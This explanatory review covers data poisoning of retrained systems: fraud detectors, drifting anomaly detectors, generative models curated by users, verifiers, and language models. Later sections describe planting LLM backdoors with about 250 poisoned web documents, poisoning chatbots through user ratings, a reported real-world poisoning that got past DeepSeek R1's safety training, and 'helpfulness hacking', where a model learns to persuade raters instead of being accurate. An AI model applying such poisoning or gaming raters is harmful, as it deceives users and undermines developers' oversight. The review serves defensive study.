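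The study compared only two retraining schedules, so it is weak evidence about how often a bank should retrain. It also didn't test a detector that was never retrained, so it can't separate the effect of poisoned training data from that of evading the detector. The stolen amounts grew by 21% to 128% a week when the thief lacked full knowledge, but the thief's strategies were designed to raise the amounts, and the customers' altered histories would have helped the thief even against a fixed model.

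Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* that even many fraudsters working together would struggle to poison a model in use, because it learns from an enormous number of payments. They therefore concentrate on evasion. Two of them, Olivier Caelen and Gianluca Bontempi, also worked on both studies of delayed labels, and Caelen works for the payment company Worldline.

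Judging from the reported poisoning rates, the thief in the Italian simulations got only about 55 to 200 frauds past the undefended detectors, or at most 0.04% of the dataset. That is far too few for an indiscriminate attack, but the thief wanted mistakes on only thirty accounts. The detectors also gave a six-month-old transfer only about 37% as much weight as a new one, which would increase the influence of recently added poison. Even so, the experiments give stronger evidence that disguised frauds get through and end up in the training data than that retraining on them makes the next theft easier.

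### Retraining on artificial frauds

Paladini and colleagues also proposed a defence that prepares the detector for disguised frauds before any arrive. It is a form of adversarial training, in which a model learns from examples made to fool it. The bank repeats these steps at every scheduled retraining:

1. Train the detector on the current data, including artificial frauds from earlier rounds.
2. Take random recent genuine transfers and change details that a thief couldn't easily copy, such as the customer's internet connection. Leave the amount and time as they were.
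3. Run the altered transfers through the detector and keep only those that it mistakes for genuine.
4. Put them in the training data in place of the originals, with the label "fraud".
5. Train the detector again.

The bank knows these labels are right without waiting for complaints, because it made the frauds itself. Discarding the artificial frauds that the detector already catches focuses the training on the ones it misses.

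The defence still needs clean initial training data. Paladini and colleagues assume that experts have inspected the bank's original training set, as they had for the Italian data. Experts inspected more than a million transfers in that case, whereas investigators can usually check only a few alerts a day. The procedure doesn't remove undetected frauds already labelled as genuine in the training set.

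The table shows the average loss from thirty victims, in thousands of euros, without and with the defence. Each figure is an average over three strategies, from cautious to greedy, with retraining every two weeks.

| Detector | No knowledge | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 256 → 63 | 316 → 87 | 673 → 295 |
| Support vector machine | 291 → 25 | 251 → 36 | 920 → 247 |
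| Neural network | 267 → 114 | 276 → 97 | 502 → 326 |
| XGBoost | 187 → 1 | 158 → 0 | 424 → 102 |
| Random forest | 55 → 4 | 81 → 14 | 294 → 89 |
| Active learning | 53 → 49 | 57 → 25 | 274 → 207 |

The defence reduced losses in 35 of the 36 tests in which the thief lacked full knowledge, by between 12.84% and 100%. The study's introduction gives a range of 31.89% to 95.55% for the harder cases, but the detailed results list 31.89% as an increase in losses, which occurred when the active-learning detector faced a cautious thief with no knowledge. When this detector was retrained weekly, losses rose by as much as 38.70% in some tests.

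Losses to a thief with full knowledge fell by between 18.12% and 84.26%. The thief still avoided detection in almost every case, because he could use an exact copy of the detector to check in advance which transfers would pass. But fewer disguised frauds could pass the improved detector, so he had fewer chances to steal.

The defence works mainly by stopping the first attempt. When a cautious thief who knew nothing about the random forest attacked it, the defence cut the median time to detection from 16 days to less than three. The defence was less useful once a fraud had gone undetected. In one test of the support vector machine, it cut the total loss from €304,903 to €96,294, but the amounts stolen each week grew more than three times as fast as without it. Such growth rates are unstable when only a few victims remain unprotected, but they fit the view of Paladini and colleagues that the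 defence handles later frauds less well. The artificial frauds include imitations of repeat thefts, but the team considers these too general to match how a thief behaves after an initial success.

The results probably overstate somewhat how well the defence works. The team used disguised frauds from its own earlier full-knowledge attack to decide how many artificial frauds each detector should learn from, so the detectors were tuned to the same kind of attack they later faced. A real bank would have to choose the number without such examples.

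### The cost in false alarms

An artificial fraud is a genuine transfer with a few changed details, and honest customers sometimes change those details too. Someone who pays a new landlord while travelling may look much like one of these frauds. The defence raised the number of false positives by between 13.37% and 82.72%, depending on the detector. If a detector wrongly flags 500 of 10,000 genuine transfers without the defence, it would wrongly flag between 567 and 914 with it.

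The team had ruled out settings that more than doubled the false positives, and adding more artificial frauds didn't always help anyway. Most detectors began to miss more disguised frauds again beyond about 30%, and the neural network's overall performance dropped sharply beyond 20%.

More false alarms can also weaken the retraining loop. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues note that investigators may ignore further alerts if too many turn out to be false. If investigators can make only 100 calls a day, each call about an honest traveller uses up a chance to confirm a real fraud. The bank could end up with fewer correctly labelled frauds for the next round, even though its detector flags more of them. The Italian simulations did not limit the number of alerts the bank could handle, so they don't measure this effect.

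### Other defences in the same test

Paladini and colleagues tested two kinds of anomaly detection, one based on a neural network and the other on distances between transfers. Neither helped consistently, because the frauds imitated the customer's usual behaviour. Averaged over the thief's strategies, losses changed by between a fall of about 32% and a rise of about 46%.

The team attributed the ups and downs mostly to the random choice of victims. If chance alone can move average losses by 30% or more, the active-learning detector's small average improvement against a thief with no knowledge and its 31.89% increase in one test both mean little. The falls of more than 80% for the random forest, the support vector machine and XGBoost when the thief lacked full knowledge are much harder to attribute to chance.

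Standard adversarial training did no better than anomaly detection. Researchers developed this version for images, and it makes small changes directly to the numbers a model receives. The team could apply it only to the neural network.

| Thief's knowledge | Standard adversarial training | Artificial frauds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% more stolen | 57% less stolen |
| Partial | 4% less | 65% less |
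| Full | 6% less | 35% less |

A fraudster can't adjust those numbers directly. The bank calculates most of them from the customer's history, so a real fraud changes many of them together. Artificial transfers reproduce these combined changes, which is probably why training on them worked better.

The comparison also suggests how the successful defence might fail. Lunghi and colleagues call adversarial training "a highly incomplete defense" because training against one type of attack typically gives no guarantee against others. Paladini and colleagues leave tests against adaptive attackers to future work. Their thief with full knowledge could check frauds against the defended detector, but did not change how it produced them.

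The thief and the artificial frauds also represented only one kind of theft, in which the criminal logs in from another device. In the other common kind, malware redirects a transfer the customer is already making, so the connection details are the customer's own. Artificial frauds with altered connection details may do little to help a detector catch this second kind.

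## What happens over many rounds of retraining

The bank simulations had no fixed detector for comparison, so they couldn't show how much retraining helped the thief. The effect is easy to calculate for a simpler detector, such as the one Kloft and Laskov (2012) studied in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, which updates its definition of normal data with every submission it accepts. An attacker who sends only submissions that pass can gradually shift that definition until the detector accepts something it would have rejected at the start.

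### A check that moves with the data

The detector treats each submission as a point in space and stores the centre, which is the average of its training data. It accepts a new point if the distance to the centre is at most r. The operator sets r by hand, and r stays fixed. Each accepted point enters the training data and so moves the centre.

With a training window of n points, every new point replaces an old one:

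new centre = old centre + (new point − dropped point) / n

An accepted point lies at most r from the centre. If the dropped point lies at the centre, each replacement moves the centre by at most r/n, so shifting it by D takes at least nD/r points. This assumes that the attacker supplies all the new data and knows where the centre is. The count is exact if the system removes the average of the window instead of an actual point, and it holds on average if the system drops a point at random.

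A detector that keeps all its data is much harder to move, because each new point makes up a smaller share of the total. Starting from n genuine points, the first attack point moves the centre by at most about r/n, and each later one moves it less. After i attack points the total shift is at most r × ln(1 + i/n), so a shift of D takes at least n × (exp(D/r) − 1) points. Nelson and Joseph found this exponential growth in the number of points needed in 2006.

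Many systems drop their oldest data, which favours the attacker. The oldest points entered when the centre was further back, so removing them also pushes the centre forward. Kloft and Laskov treat this as similar to removing the average, but working through the same attack step by step shows that, over a long attack, the centre moves about 2r for every n points, twice as far as when the system drops points at random. The table gives the approximate number of attack points for n = 1,000.

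| Shift of the centre | Window, random point dropped | Window, oldest point dropped | All data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1,000 | 690 | 1,720 |
| 3r | 3,000 | 1,670 | 19,100 |
| 5r | 5,000 | 2,670 | 147,000 |

An operator could also drop the old point most similar to the new one, which keeps the rest of the window varied. Kloft and Laskov simulated this with a window of 100 points, and the centre still moved at a steady rate. With only two features per point, the centre moved about as slowly as in a detector that keeps everything. With 100 features, it moved faster than in a detector that removes the average.

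### The cost of a long memory

Keeping all past data protects the detector from attackers but stops it from adapting to legitimate changes in behaviour. Suppose a detector has 10,000 stored points and receives 100 new ones a day. Ten days after customers change their behaviour, the new behaviour makes up only 9% of its data. If the detector kept a window of only the latest 1,000 points, all of them would by then reflect the new behaviour. Kloft and Laskov consider unlimited memory impractical for this reason, and suggest a large window as a compromise. A window ten times as long forces the attacker to send ten times as many points, but it also takes ten times as long to fill with new behaviour.

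The check can't distinguish gradual honest change from gradual poisoning, because both produce acceptable points slightly to one side of the centre. An operator who has to keep up with real change, as with the Android malware that Haque and colleagues studied, needs another way to limit the attacker.

### When attackers supply only part of the data

Honest submissions normally keep arriving during an attack, and they pull the centre back. Let v be the attacker's share of submissions and d the current shift. Kloft and Laskov assume that honest points average out at the original centre and that the detector accepts all of them. For a detector that removes the average, an attack point moves the centre forward by at most r/n, and an honest one moves it back by d/n on average. The expected change per submission is then at most

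(v × r − (1 − v) × d) / n

This is zero when d = rv/(1 − v), so the expected shift does not exceed that value however long the attack continues. The limit is about 0.053r if the attacker supplies 5% of the data, 0.25r at 20%, and r at 50%.

This limit doesn't depend on the window length n. A longer window only slows the approach to the limit and reduces the random variation around it. With v = 5%, the expected shift reaches about 61% of the limit after n submissions and 94% after 3n. In a simulation with n = 100,000, the average shift followed the formula closely over 500,000 submissions.

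To reduce the eventual damage, the operator has to reduce the attacker's share of the data. Limiting how much each account can submit would help, unless the attacker opens more accounts. The relevant share is the attacker's share of the data behind a particular decision, which may be far higher than their share overall. If a customer makes 20 payments a month and a thief adds five, the thief supplies 20% of that customer's payment history, even if stolen payments are very rare across the bank.

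### When the check rejects honest points

The limit depends on the detector continuing to accept every honest point, an assumption that Kloft and Laskov themselves call unrealistic. Once the centre has moved, the detector rejects some honest points on the far side because they fall outside the accepted region, and these points would have pulled the centre back the most.

Suppose honest points are spread evenly along a line, up to r on either side of the original centre. If the centre moves forward by d, the detector rejects a share d/(2r) of them, and the ones it accepts lie on average only d/2 behind the centre. An attacker with 5% of the submissions can now move the centre by about 0.11r, twice the earlier figure. If the attacker has more than 20%, the honest points can no longer offset the attacker's points, and the centre keeps moving until it is 2r from its original position, where the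 detector rejects all honest data.

Kloft and Laskov therefore add an alarm on false rejections. If the detector rejects more than a share α of honest points, the system returns to an earlier safe state and stops updating for a time. The expected shift is then at most

r × (v + α(1 − v)) / ((1 − v)(1 − α))

With v = 5%, this gives 0.058r for an alarm at 0.5% and 0.063r for one at 1%. The proof also assumes that honest data are symmetric around the original centre in the direction of the attack. (The 2012 paper prints the formal condition for a reset with its inequality reversed, but the surrounding text makes the meaning clear.)

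In the line example, an alarm at 1% would go off once the centre had moved by 0.02r. But a real change in customers' behaviour would set it off too, and returning to the safe state would discard what the detector had learned about that change. An attacker who wanted to keep the detector out of date could presumably trigger the alarm on purpose.

The operator also has to know which rejected points were honest. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding back new data, for instance for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the rate of false rejections. In their experiments, they measured this rate on a separate set of requests known to be harmless. Such a verified set also goes out of date.

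### Tests on web traffic

In an earlier version of the paper, Kloft and Laskov (2010) tested these results on requests to web servers. They used 2,950 genuine requests recorded at a German research institute and 69 malicious ones covering 20 known exploits. The detector compared requests by the three-byte sequences they contained.

In one experiment, the attacker supplied all the new data. The detector kept a window of 250 requests, and each new request replaced the old one most similar to it. The detector came to accept each exploit after the attacker had added at most about 88 requests, or 35% of the window. Its centre moved at a steady rate, as in the simulations.

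The team also considered an attacker who controls only part of the traffic. They trained the detector on 1,000 genuine requests and set r so that the detector flagged 0.1% of genuine traffic. The exploits lay between 0.058r and 0.179r outside the accepted region. According to the formula rv/(1 − v), an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to move the centre that far.

The team then simulated the attack on the exploit with the highest predicted share, 15.2%, using 0.5% as the highest acceptable rate of false rejections. The attack failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%. This closely matches the prediction, but the simulation covered only one exploit.

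Kloft and Laskov argue that generating 5% or more of the traffic to a busy site would take a great deal of resources. But at a site with 10,000 honest requests a day, a 15.2% share is only about 1,800 requests. The exploits were also close to the boundary from the start, partly because the team had made them resemble ordinary requests in everything but their malicious content.

### Guarantees against attackers who watch the model

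Kloft and Laskov derived their limit for one simple kind of detector. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) developed a general method for calculating such limits, called certificates. As far as they knew, earlier certificates covered only attackers who choose their poisoned data before training. Theirs covers an attacker who sees the model after each update and uses it to choose the next poisoned point. Their certificate depends on the attacker's share of the data, whereas the guarantee from partition voting depends on the number of poisoned items, which can grow with every round.

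The certificate rests on four assumptions:

- Each submission has the same fixed probability of coming from the attacker.
- Honest submissions come from a distribution that doesn't change.
- Poisoned points stay within a fixed region that the operator knows.
- The model eventually settles into a stable pattern of variation, and the certificate limits the average damage over that long run, not the worst moment.

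To calculate a certificate, the operator chooses a function λ that gives a number to every possible state of the model. The limit is the largest value, over all model states and all permitted poisoned points, of

damage + expected change in λ at the next update

In the long run, the increases and decreases in λ cancel out, so the average damage equals the average of this sum, which can't exceed the sum's largest value. Any choice of λ gives a valid upper limit, but finding one that gives a low limit takes skill.

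The same reasoning gives the limit for the moving centre. Let the damage be the shift d, and let λ = nd/(1 − v). If the detector accepts all honest points, the expected change in λ is at most rv/(1 − v) − d. The expected change plus the damage is therefore at most rv/(1 − v), whatever the current shift.

Bose and colleagues calculated certificates for two tasks. One was to classify items with a linear model, which adds up weighted features. During training, the operator penalises large weights with strength σ, which keeps their overall size below 1/σ. If features are scaled to a length of at most 1, the model's loss on any example ranges from 0, for a clearly correct prediction, to at most 1 + 1/σ. This crude ceiling falls from about 334 to 18 as the penalty rises from 0.003 to 0.06, the range the team tried. A certificate can be much lower because it also takes account of how little of the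 data is poisoned.

The team tested linear models on three image collections with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned. They used some pairs of classes, such as the digits 4 and 9, to choose a learning rate and penalty that balanced accuracy without an attack against the certified limit on damage. They then tested these settings on another pair, such as 1 and 7. None of the three attacks they tried exceeded the limit. A valid certificate guarantees this, so the result doesn't show how close the limit is to the damage a better attack could do. On a dataset of helpfulness and correctness ratings for language-model answers, poorly chosen settings left the model more vulnerable.

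The other task was to estimate an average, and the defence added random noise to each update. Bose and colleagues chose the noise using ten artificial distributions with 20 features and tested it on 50 others, where it gave much smaller errors than no defence. The reason is unclear, because more noise increases both the ordinary error and the certified limit in their published formulas. This result therefore supports the method less strongly than the tests on linear models do.

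ServiceNow, a software company whose research group took part in the work, says in its summary *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning* that the method is valuable for fraud detection and for models trained on user feedback. So far the tests cover only averages and linear models, and Bose and colleagues leave deep neural networks to later work. A typical retraining loop also breaks two of the method's assumptions, because honest behaviour changes and the admission check may change too. If the check changes, the fixed region would have to include every point the check might ever accept.

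### Models retrained on selected outputs

In some retraining loops, users submit choices instead of data. An image generator may show several pictures, let the user pick one, and train the next model on the chosen ones. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) report an earlier result by Ferbach and colleagues (2024) that repeated training on honest choices moves such a model towards the outputs users like best. Wei and Zhang ask what happens if a competitor pays some users to choose badly.

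Let φ be the share of malicious users. Let h(x) measure the appeal of output x to honest users and m(x) its appeal to malicious ones. If each user chooses from a very large number of outputs, and the next model reproduces the chosen outputs exactly, then

new share of x = old share of x × [(1 − φ) × h(x) / average h + φ × m(x) / average m]

The averages are over the current model's outputs, so each round multiplies an output's share by its relative appeal. Even a modest preference therefore builds up quickly.

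Suppose a model produces two styles, A and B, equally often. Honest users are three times as likely to pick A, and malicious users three times as likely to pick B. If all users are honest, A's share rises to 75% after one round and 90% after two. If 20% of users are malicious, it rises to 65% and then 75%, so the attack slows A's rise but A still takes over eventually. If 40% are malicious, A's share settles at 70%. In this example, A takes over completely only if no more than a quarter of users are malicious.

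Wei and Zhang prove a more general version. The outputs keep getting more appealing to honest users if the malicious users' preferences correlate positively with theirs. If the correlation is negative, the outputs may become less appealing, depending on how many malicious users there are and how strongly they disagree with the honest ones.

#### The CIFAR-10 experiment

To test this, Wei and Zhang repeatedly retrained an image generator on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They assumed that users preferred the classes in numerical order, from 0 (airplanes) to 9 (trucks), and scored each image as 10 minus its class number. In every round, the generator made 50,000 images. A reward model, trained to predict users' preferences from comparisons between pairs of images, helped select 25,000 of them for the next round of training.

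With honest comparisons, the generator produced more and more airplanes. The attacker then reversed 20% of the comparisons. When the attacker picked these at random, results varied between runs, but the generator still made a reasonable share of airplanes and cars. When the attacker picked the comparisons to do the most damage, the generator ended up making mostly horses, ships and trucks, the three least popular classes. (The paper's text calls the last of these frogs, but its own list gives class 9 as trucks.)

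After one round, the average score was 6.36 with honest selection and between 5.47 and 5.65 under the targeted attacks. An even mix of the ten classes would score 5.5, so a single round of attack roughly cancelled the effect of honest selection. Over the later rounds, the model's output shifted against users' preferences. Image quality didn't get noticeably worse, so an operator who checked only that could have missed the attack.

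The attack did far more damage than a 20% share of malicious users did in the example with two styles. This is probably because the attacker chose the most influential comparisons, and the reward model then applied what it had learned from them to every image. An attacker can therefore influence the selected data much more than the comparisons.

These conditions favoured the attacker, which had a sample of honest users' preferences and knew what share of the comparisons it could reverse. Real preferences are also less uniform than a fixed ranking of ten classes.

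#### Why real data didn't solve the problem

Adding real data in every round is a common way to keep a model stable when it is retrained on its own outputs. Wei and Zhang mixed real CIFAR-10 images into the training data in several proportions. This brought the generator's output closer to the ordinary mix of classes, but not to the mix users preferred.

Real images don't show which images users would choose. In the example with two styles, suppose that half of each round's training data is real and that this half contains equal amounts of A and B. A's share then settles at about 68% if all users are honest, and at about 32%, instead of falling to zero, if all are malicious. The real data limits the damage from malicious users but reduces the influence of honest users just as much.

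Wei and Zhang also doubt that removing unusual choices would work, because it could discard the honest preferences of minority groups and because they designed their attack to keep the false preferences from differing too much from the real ones. They did not test any defence of this kind.

### Retraining on what a verifier accepts

An operator can replace users' choices with a verifier, a program that judges whether an output is correct, for example by running generated code against a set of tests. A competitor can't pay a verifier to choose badly, but its mistakes build up in the same way as users' preferences. If the model trains only on accepted outputs and reproduces them exactly, each kind of output changes its share according to how often the verifier accepts it:

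new share = old share × acceptance rate / average acceptance rate

Suppose 70% of a model's answers are correct, 29% contain ordinary errors and 1% contain errors that the verifier rarely detects. It accepts 90% of the correct answers, 20% of those with ordinary errors and 99% of the rest.

| Rounds of retraining | Correct | Ordinary errors | Disguised errors | Share the verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
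| 0 | 70% | 29% | 1% | 70% |
| 1 | 90% | 8% | 1% | 84% |
| 4 | 98% | 0.1% | 2% | 90% |
| 20 | 91% | 0% | 9% | 91% |
| 45 | 49% | 0% | 51% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 0% | 99.5% | 99% |

The model improves quickly at first because ordinary errors disappear. The disguised errors then grow by about 10% relative to the correct answers in every round and eventually replace them. The verifier accepts a growing share of the outputs, so an operator who relied on its verdicts would think the model was steadily improving. The operator would need an independent check of the answers to detect the decline.

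A verifier's overall accuracy is a poor guide to which errors the model will learn. If the verifier rejects correct answers at random, it removes some useful data but doesn't push the model towards any particular error. An error that passes the verifier as often as correct answers do stays in the same proportion to them. If it passes more often, it becomes more common with each round of retraining, however rare it was at first, so an attacker who knows of such an error may need to plant only a few examples.

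Real models don't copy their training data exactly, and operators usually add other data, so the actual pace will differ. The calculation still suggests that adding a second verifier would help. Suppose it accepts 90% of the correct answers that pass the first verifier, but only half of the disguised errors. Then 81% of correct answers and about 50% of disguised errors pass both checks, so disguised errors now become a smaller share of the data every round. The second verifier can be quite inaccurate as long as it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

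## Language models that learn from web text, user feedback and generated data

Outside submissions enter a language model's training at several points. Developers first pretrain the model on text collected largely from the web, then fine-tune it on sample answers and on people's ratings of its own answers. Some of the text at either stage may come from other language models. Web pages, ratings and generated text can all be poisoned, but an operator has different material to check each one against.

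### Web text

An operator can compare the claims on a web page with other pages or a reference work, and use an integrity hash to see whether the page has changed since someone listed it. These checks work better against false statements than against backdoors, because a page that plants a backdoor needn't contain any claim that a reference work could contradict.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many such pages an attacker needs. The team, from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). Larger models were generally trained on more text, at about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The team placed 100,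 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in this text, intended to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. The table shows what share of the training text 250 of these documents make up, and how many would make up 0.001% of it.

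| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Poisoned documents in a 0.001% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 71 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 238 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 833 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1,548 |

An operator should therefore judge a filter by how many poisoned documents remain. If a filter reduces poison to 0.001% of the text, the smallest model is trained on fewer poisoned documents than the 100 with which the attack failed, but the largest is trained on about six times as many as the attack needed.

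The share of poisoned documents a filter must catch also depends on how many the attacker plants. To leave no more than 100, it must catch 60% of 250 poisoned documents, 96% of 2,500 or 99.6% of 25,000. The number of clean documents it wrongly rejects grows with the amount of clean data. If the largest model's text came from 260 million pages of 1,000 tokens each, a filter that wrongly rejected 1% of clean pages would discard 2.6 million of them, or about 10,000 for each poisoned page if the collection contained 250.

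In the detector that Kloft and Laskov studied, the attacker's share of the data limited how far the attacker could move the centre, because honest submissions pulled it back. Ordinary web pages rarely contain an attacker's trigger, so they probably do less to counteract a backdoor, though they may still have some effect. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues gave a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

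In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. The team trained two older models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. With Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

These experiments leave out much of what a real attack would face. A filter for unpredictable text might remove random gibberish, but Souly and colleagues left data filtering to later work. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic safety training. More complex behaviour, such as harmful actions by an AI agent, may need more poisoned documents, and the pattern may not hold for models far larger than 13 billion parameters. The defender has one advantage because the attacker must commit to the poisoned documents first, and the defender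 can then inspect both the data and the model.

Getting 250 documents into a web collection seems feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset. That is more than 1,600 times the share that 250 documents took up in the largest model's data.

Poisoning has also been reported outside the laboratory. According to Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from it, which let users get past the model's safety training. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, so it is weaker evidence than an independent investigation.

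### Ratings from users

Many chatbots let users mark an answer as good or bad, and developers periodically train the model on these ratings. One method, KTO, compares the probability of an answer under the model being trained with its probability under the original model:

r = log(probability under the new model / probability under the original model)

It then adjusts the model to reduce

loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

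Here f is 1 for a liked answer and −1 for a disliked one, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets the strength of the effect, and z is the new model's average value of r on that prompt. Training makes liked answers more probable and disliked ones less probable. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true or who rated it.

Developers have often regarded user ratings as low-risk because users can't write the model's answers, one person's ratings are a tiny part of the total, and many researchers believed that training on ratings changed a model's style more than its knowledge. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested these assumptions with an attacker who could only write prompts and rate the answers. Most tests used 2,000 training examples, of which 200 were poisoned. The main model was Zephyr-7B, a small open model with seven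 billion parameters.

| Content the attacker promoted | Chosen in a two-option test | Produced in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | 5% before, 51% to 65% after | No lasting effect |
| False financial news | 34% before, 81% after | No lasting effect |
| Insecure program code | 53% after | 60% after |

The weaker version of the attack on the invented animal left the model close to the 50% accuracy expected from guessing between two options, a large drop for a model that had almost always chosen correctly. But when the team asked an open-ended question about what the animal was, the model gave its original answer, even after training on datasets of up to 5,000 examples with as many as 40% poisoned. With 5,000 poisoned examples among 10,000, false claims appeared in 16% of open-ended answers. The insecure-code attack needed fewer poisoned examples. Hillel and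 colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it can already do than to replace what it knows.

The number of poisoned ratings again mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. According to the team, this is because the poisoned ratings all push the model in the same direction, while the ordinary ones concern other subjects and don't push it back.

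The attack was much weaker with DPO, a common method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Hillel and colleagues report an effect of 11% in the two-option test and 5% in open-ended answers, though they describe it as comparable to the effect with KTO.

The study shows that a few hundred ratings can change a small model's behaviour in a simulated feedback system. Whether coordinated users could do the same to a commercial chatbot is speculation, because the team couldn't test the safeguards its developer might use. Ratings are hard to compare because a chatbot usually writes a new answer for each user, so each answer may have only one rating. The developer could have its own staff check a sample of the liked answers to get a second opinion.

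### Agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, has many people rate the same text. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the model at the core of this rule:

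predicted rating = μ + rater's generosity + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The constant μ is the general tendency to give good ratings. The algorithm estimates all the other values from past ratings, including each rater's viewpoint, a single number that mostly reflects political orientation. X can show a note if its score exceeds 0.40.

Suppose μ is 0.2, every rater has a generosity of 0, and two groups of the same size have viewpoints of −1 and +1. If the first group rates a note 1 and the second rates it 0, the best fit is a score of 0.3 and a note viewpoint of −0.5, so X doesn't show the note. If both groups rate it 1, the score is 0.8 and X can show it. (This ignores the algorithm's small penalties on large values.) Adding supporters from one group doesn't raise the score much, because the algorithm attributes their support to a shared viewpoint, so the rule is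 harder to defeat with extra accounts than a majority vote is.

#### Benefits

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found benefits from Community Notes. One found that 97% of the notes it examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. In another, reposts of misleading posts fell by 46% after a note appeared. The evidence is less favourable on coverage and speed. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that X had published only 8.3% of submitted notes by January 2025, with an average delay of 26 hours. By then most people who will see a post have usually seen it. The same paper cites a study in which 74% of misleading posts with an accurate note never had that note shown to users.

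#### Manipulation

An attacker can try to fake the agreement that the rule requires by using accounts that appear to hold opposing views. Selvam and colleagues simulated this attack on real ratings from X. Among notes with below-median scores and at least ten ratings, as many as 10.7% could have been pushed over the threshold with fewer than ten additional ratings each. That figure assumes the attacker's accounts cover the full range of viewpoints found among real raters. It was 7.0% with the narrower range that the simulated accounts reached. None of the notes that raters had clearly rejected could be promoted with so few ratings.

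The simulation covered only the core of the algorithm. X has other safeguards, including checks for accounts that often rate the same notes in the same way. A promoted note also attracts more raters, who may vote it down again. Four of the study's seven authors worked for xAI, the company that ran Community Notes. X added a new check as a result of the study. X asks some contributors to rate particular notes, and the check recalculates a note's score from these ratings alone. If the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X doesn't show the note.

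Attackers can't control which notes X asks them about, so asking contributors at random makes an attack more expensive. Selvam and colleagues estimate that an attack needing ten ratings would cost about $30 without this defence. If X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, the attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost to about $3,000. These figures come from a simple cost model, not from attacks on the defended system.

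Other attackers may want to suppress accurate notes. Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters, some of whom were hostile and marked down notes they knew were helpful. A hostile minority of 5% to 20% could suppress the notes it targeted. When about 12% of raters consistently did this, even without coordinating, the algorithm published no helpful notes.

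X's code removes raters who often disagree with the final outcome. This worked while hostile raters were few, but at about 12% they began to determine the outcome, so the filter no longer identified them as unreliable. The Dawid-Skene method failed in the same way when Sybil identities won the first vote. The simulated system was unreliable even without hostile raters, and failed to publish more than 40% of helpful notes in every realistic setting tested. Both studies show what an attack could achieve, but neither shows that anyone has carried one out on X, although Truong and colleagues cite reports of politically motivated down-rating.

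#### Training models on these ratings

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed letting language models write notes while people continued to rate them, and training the models on those ratings. A second model would predict how users with different viewpoints would rate a draft and calculate its likely score. The writing model would learn to produce notes with high scores. A one-sided group of raters should then have less influence than in ordinary feedback training.

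The proposal also identifies a serious risk it calls "helpfulness hacking". Raters may find a well-written but false note helpful, so a model that learns from their ratings could become better at persuading them without becoming more accurate. A more capable model could find plausible evidence for almost any claim.

X now uses a version of this system. SpaceXAI, as the company is now called, trained a version of its Grok model on Community Notes data, and its Community Writer uses this model alongside an ordinary version of Grok. Miller and colleagues, who work there, report that from 2 to 29 June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, while using only 22% of all ratings. X showed 86% more notes per day, from people and AI writers combined, in the four weeks to 20 September 2026 than in the four weeks to 1 September 2025, the day before the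 first AI writer joined.

Outside developers can also run AI writers. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), raters found 13.07% of one such writer's notes helpful, and 84.7% of human writers had a lower rate.

These results show that raters like many AI-written notes, but not how many of those notes are true. The 2024 study that found 97% of notes accurate was done before AI writers joined. The Community Writer's filters mostly can't determine whether notes are true either, because SpaceXAI trained several of them to predict the same ratings. A false note that appeals to raters could pass these filters and then the human vote. If the company trained later models on the published notes, the error could spread the way a verifier's mistakes can.

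SpaceXAI's paper also describes how the company screens new AI writers. At least 95% of a writer's latest 50 notes must contain working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for abuse. Another model checks whether the notes address the post's claims without expressing opinions. None of these checks establishes that a note is true. One filter in the Community Writer comes closer by comparing pictures and video in a post with screenshots of the sources that the note cites. This cross-check uses outside sources and doesn't depend on what raters like.

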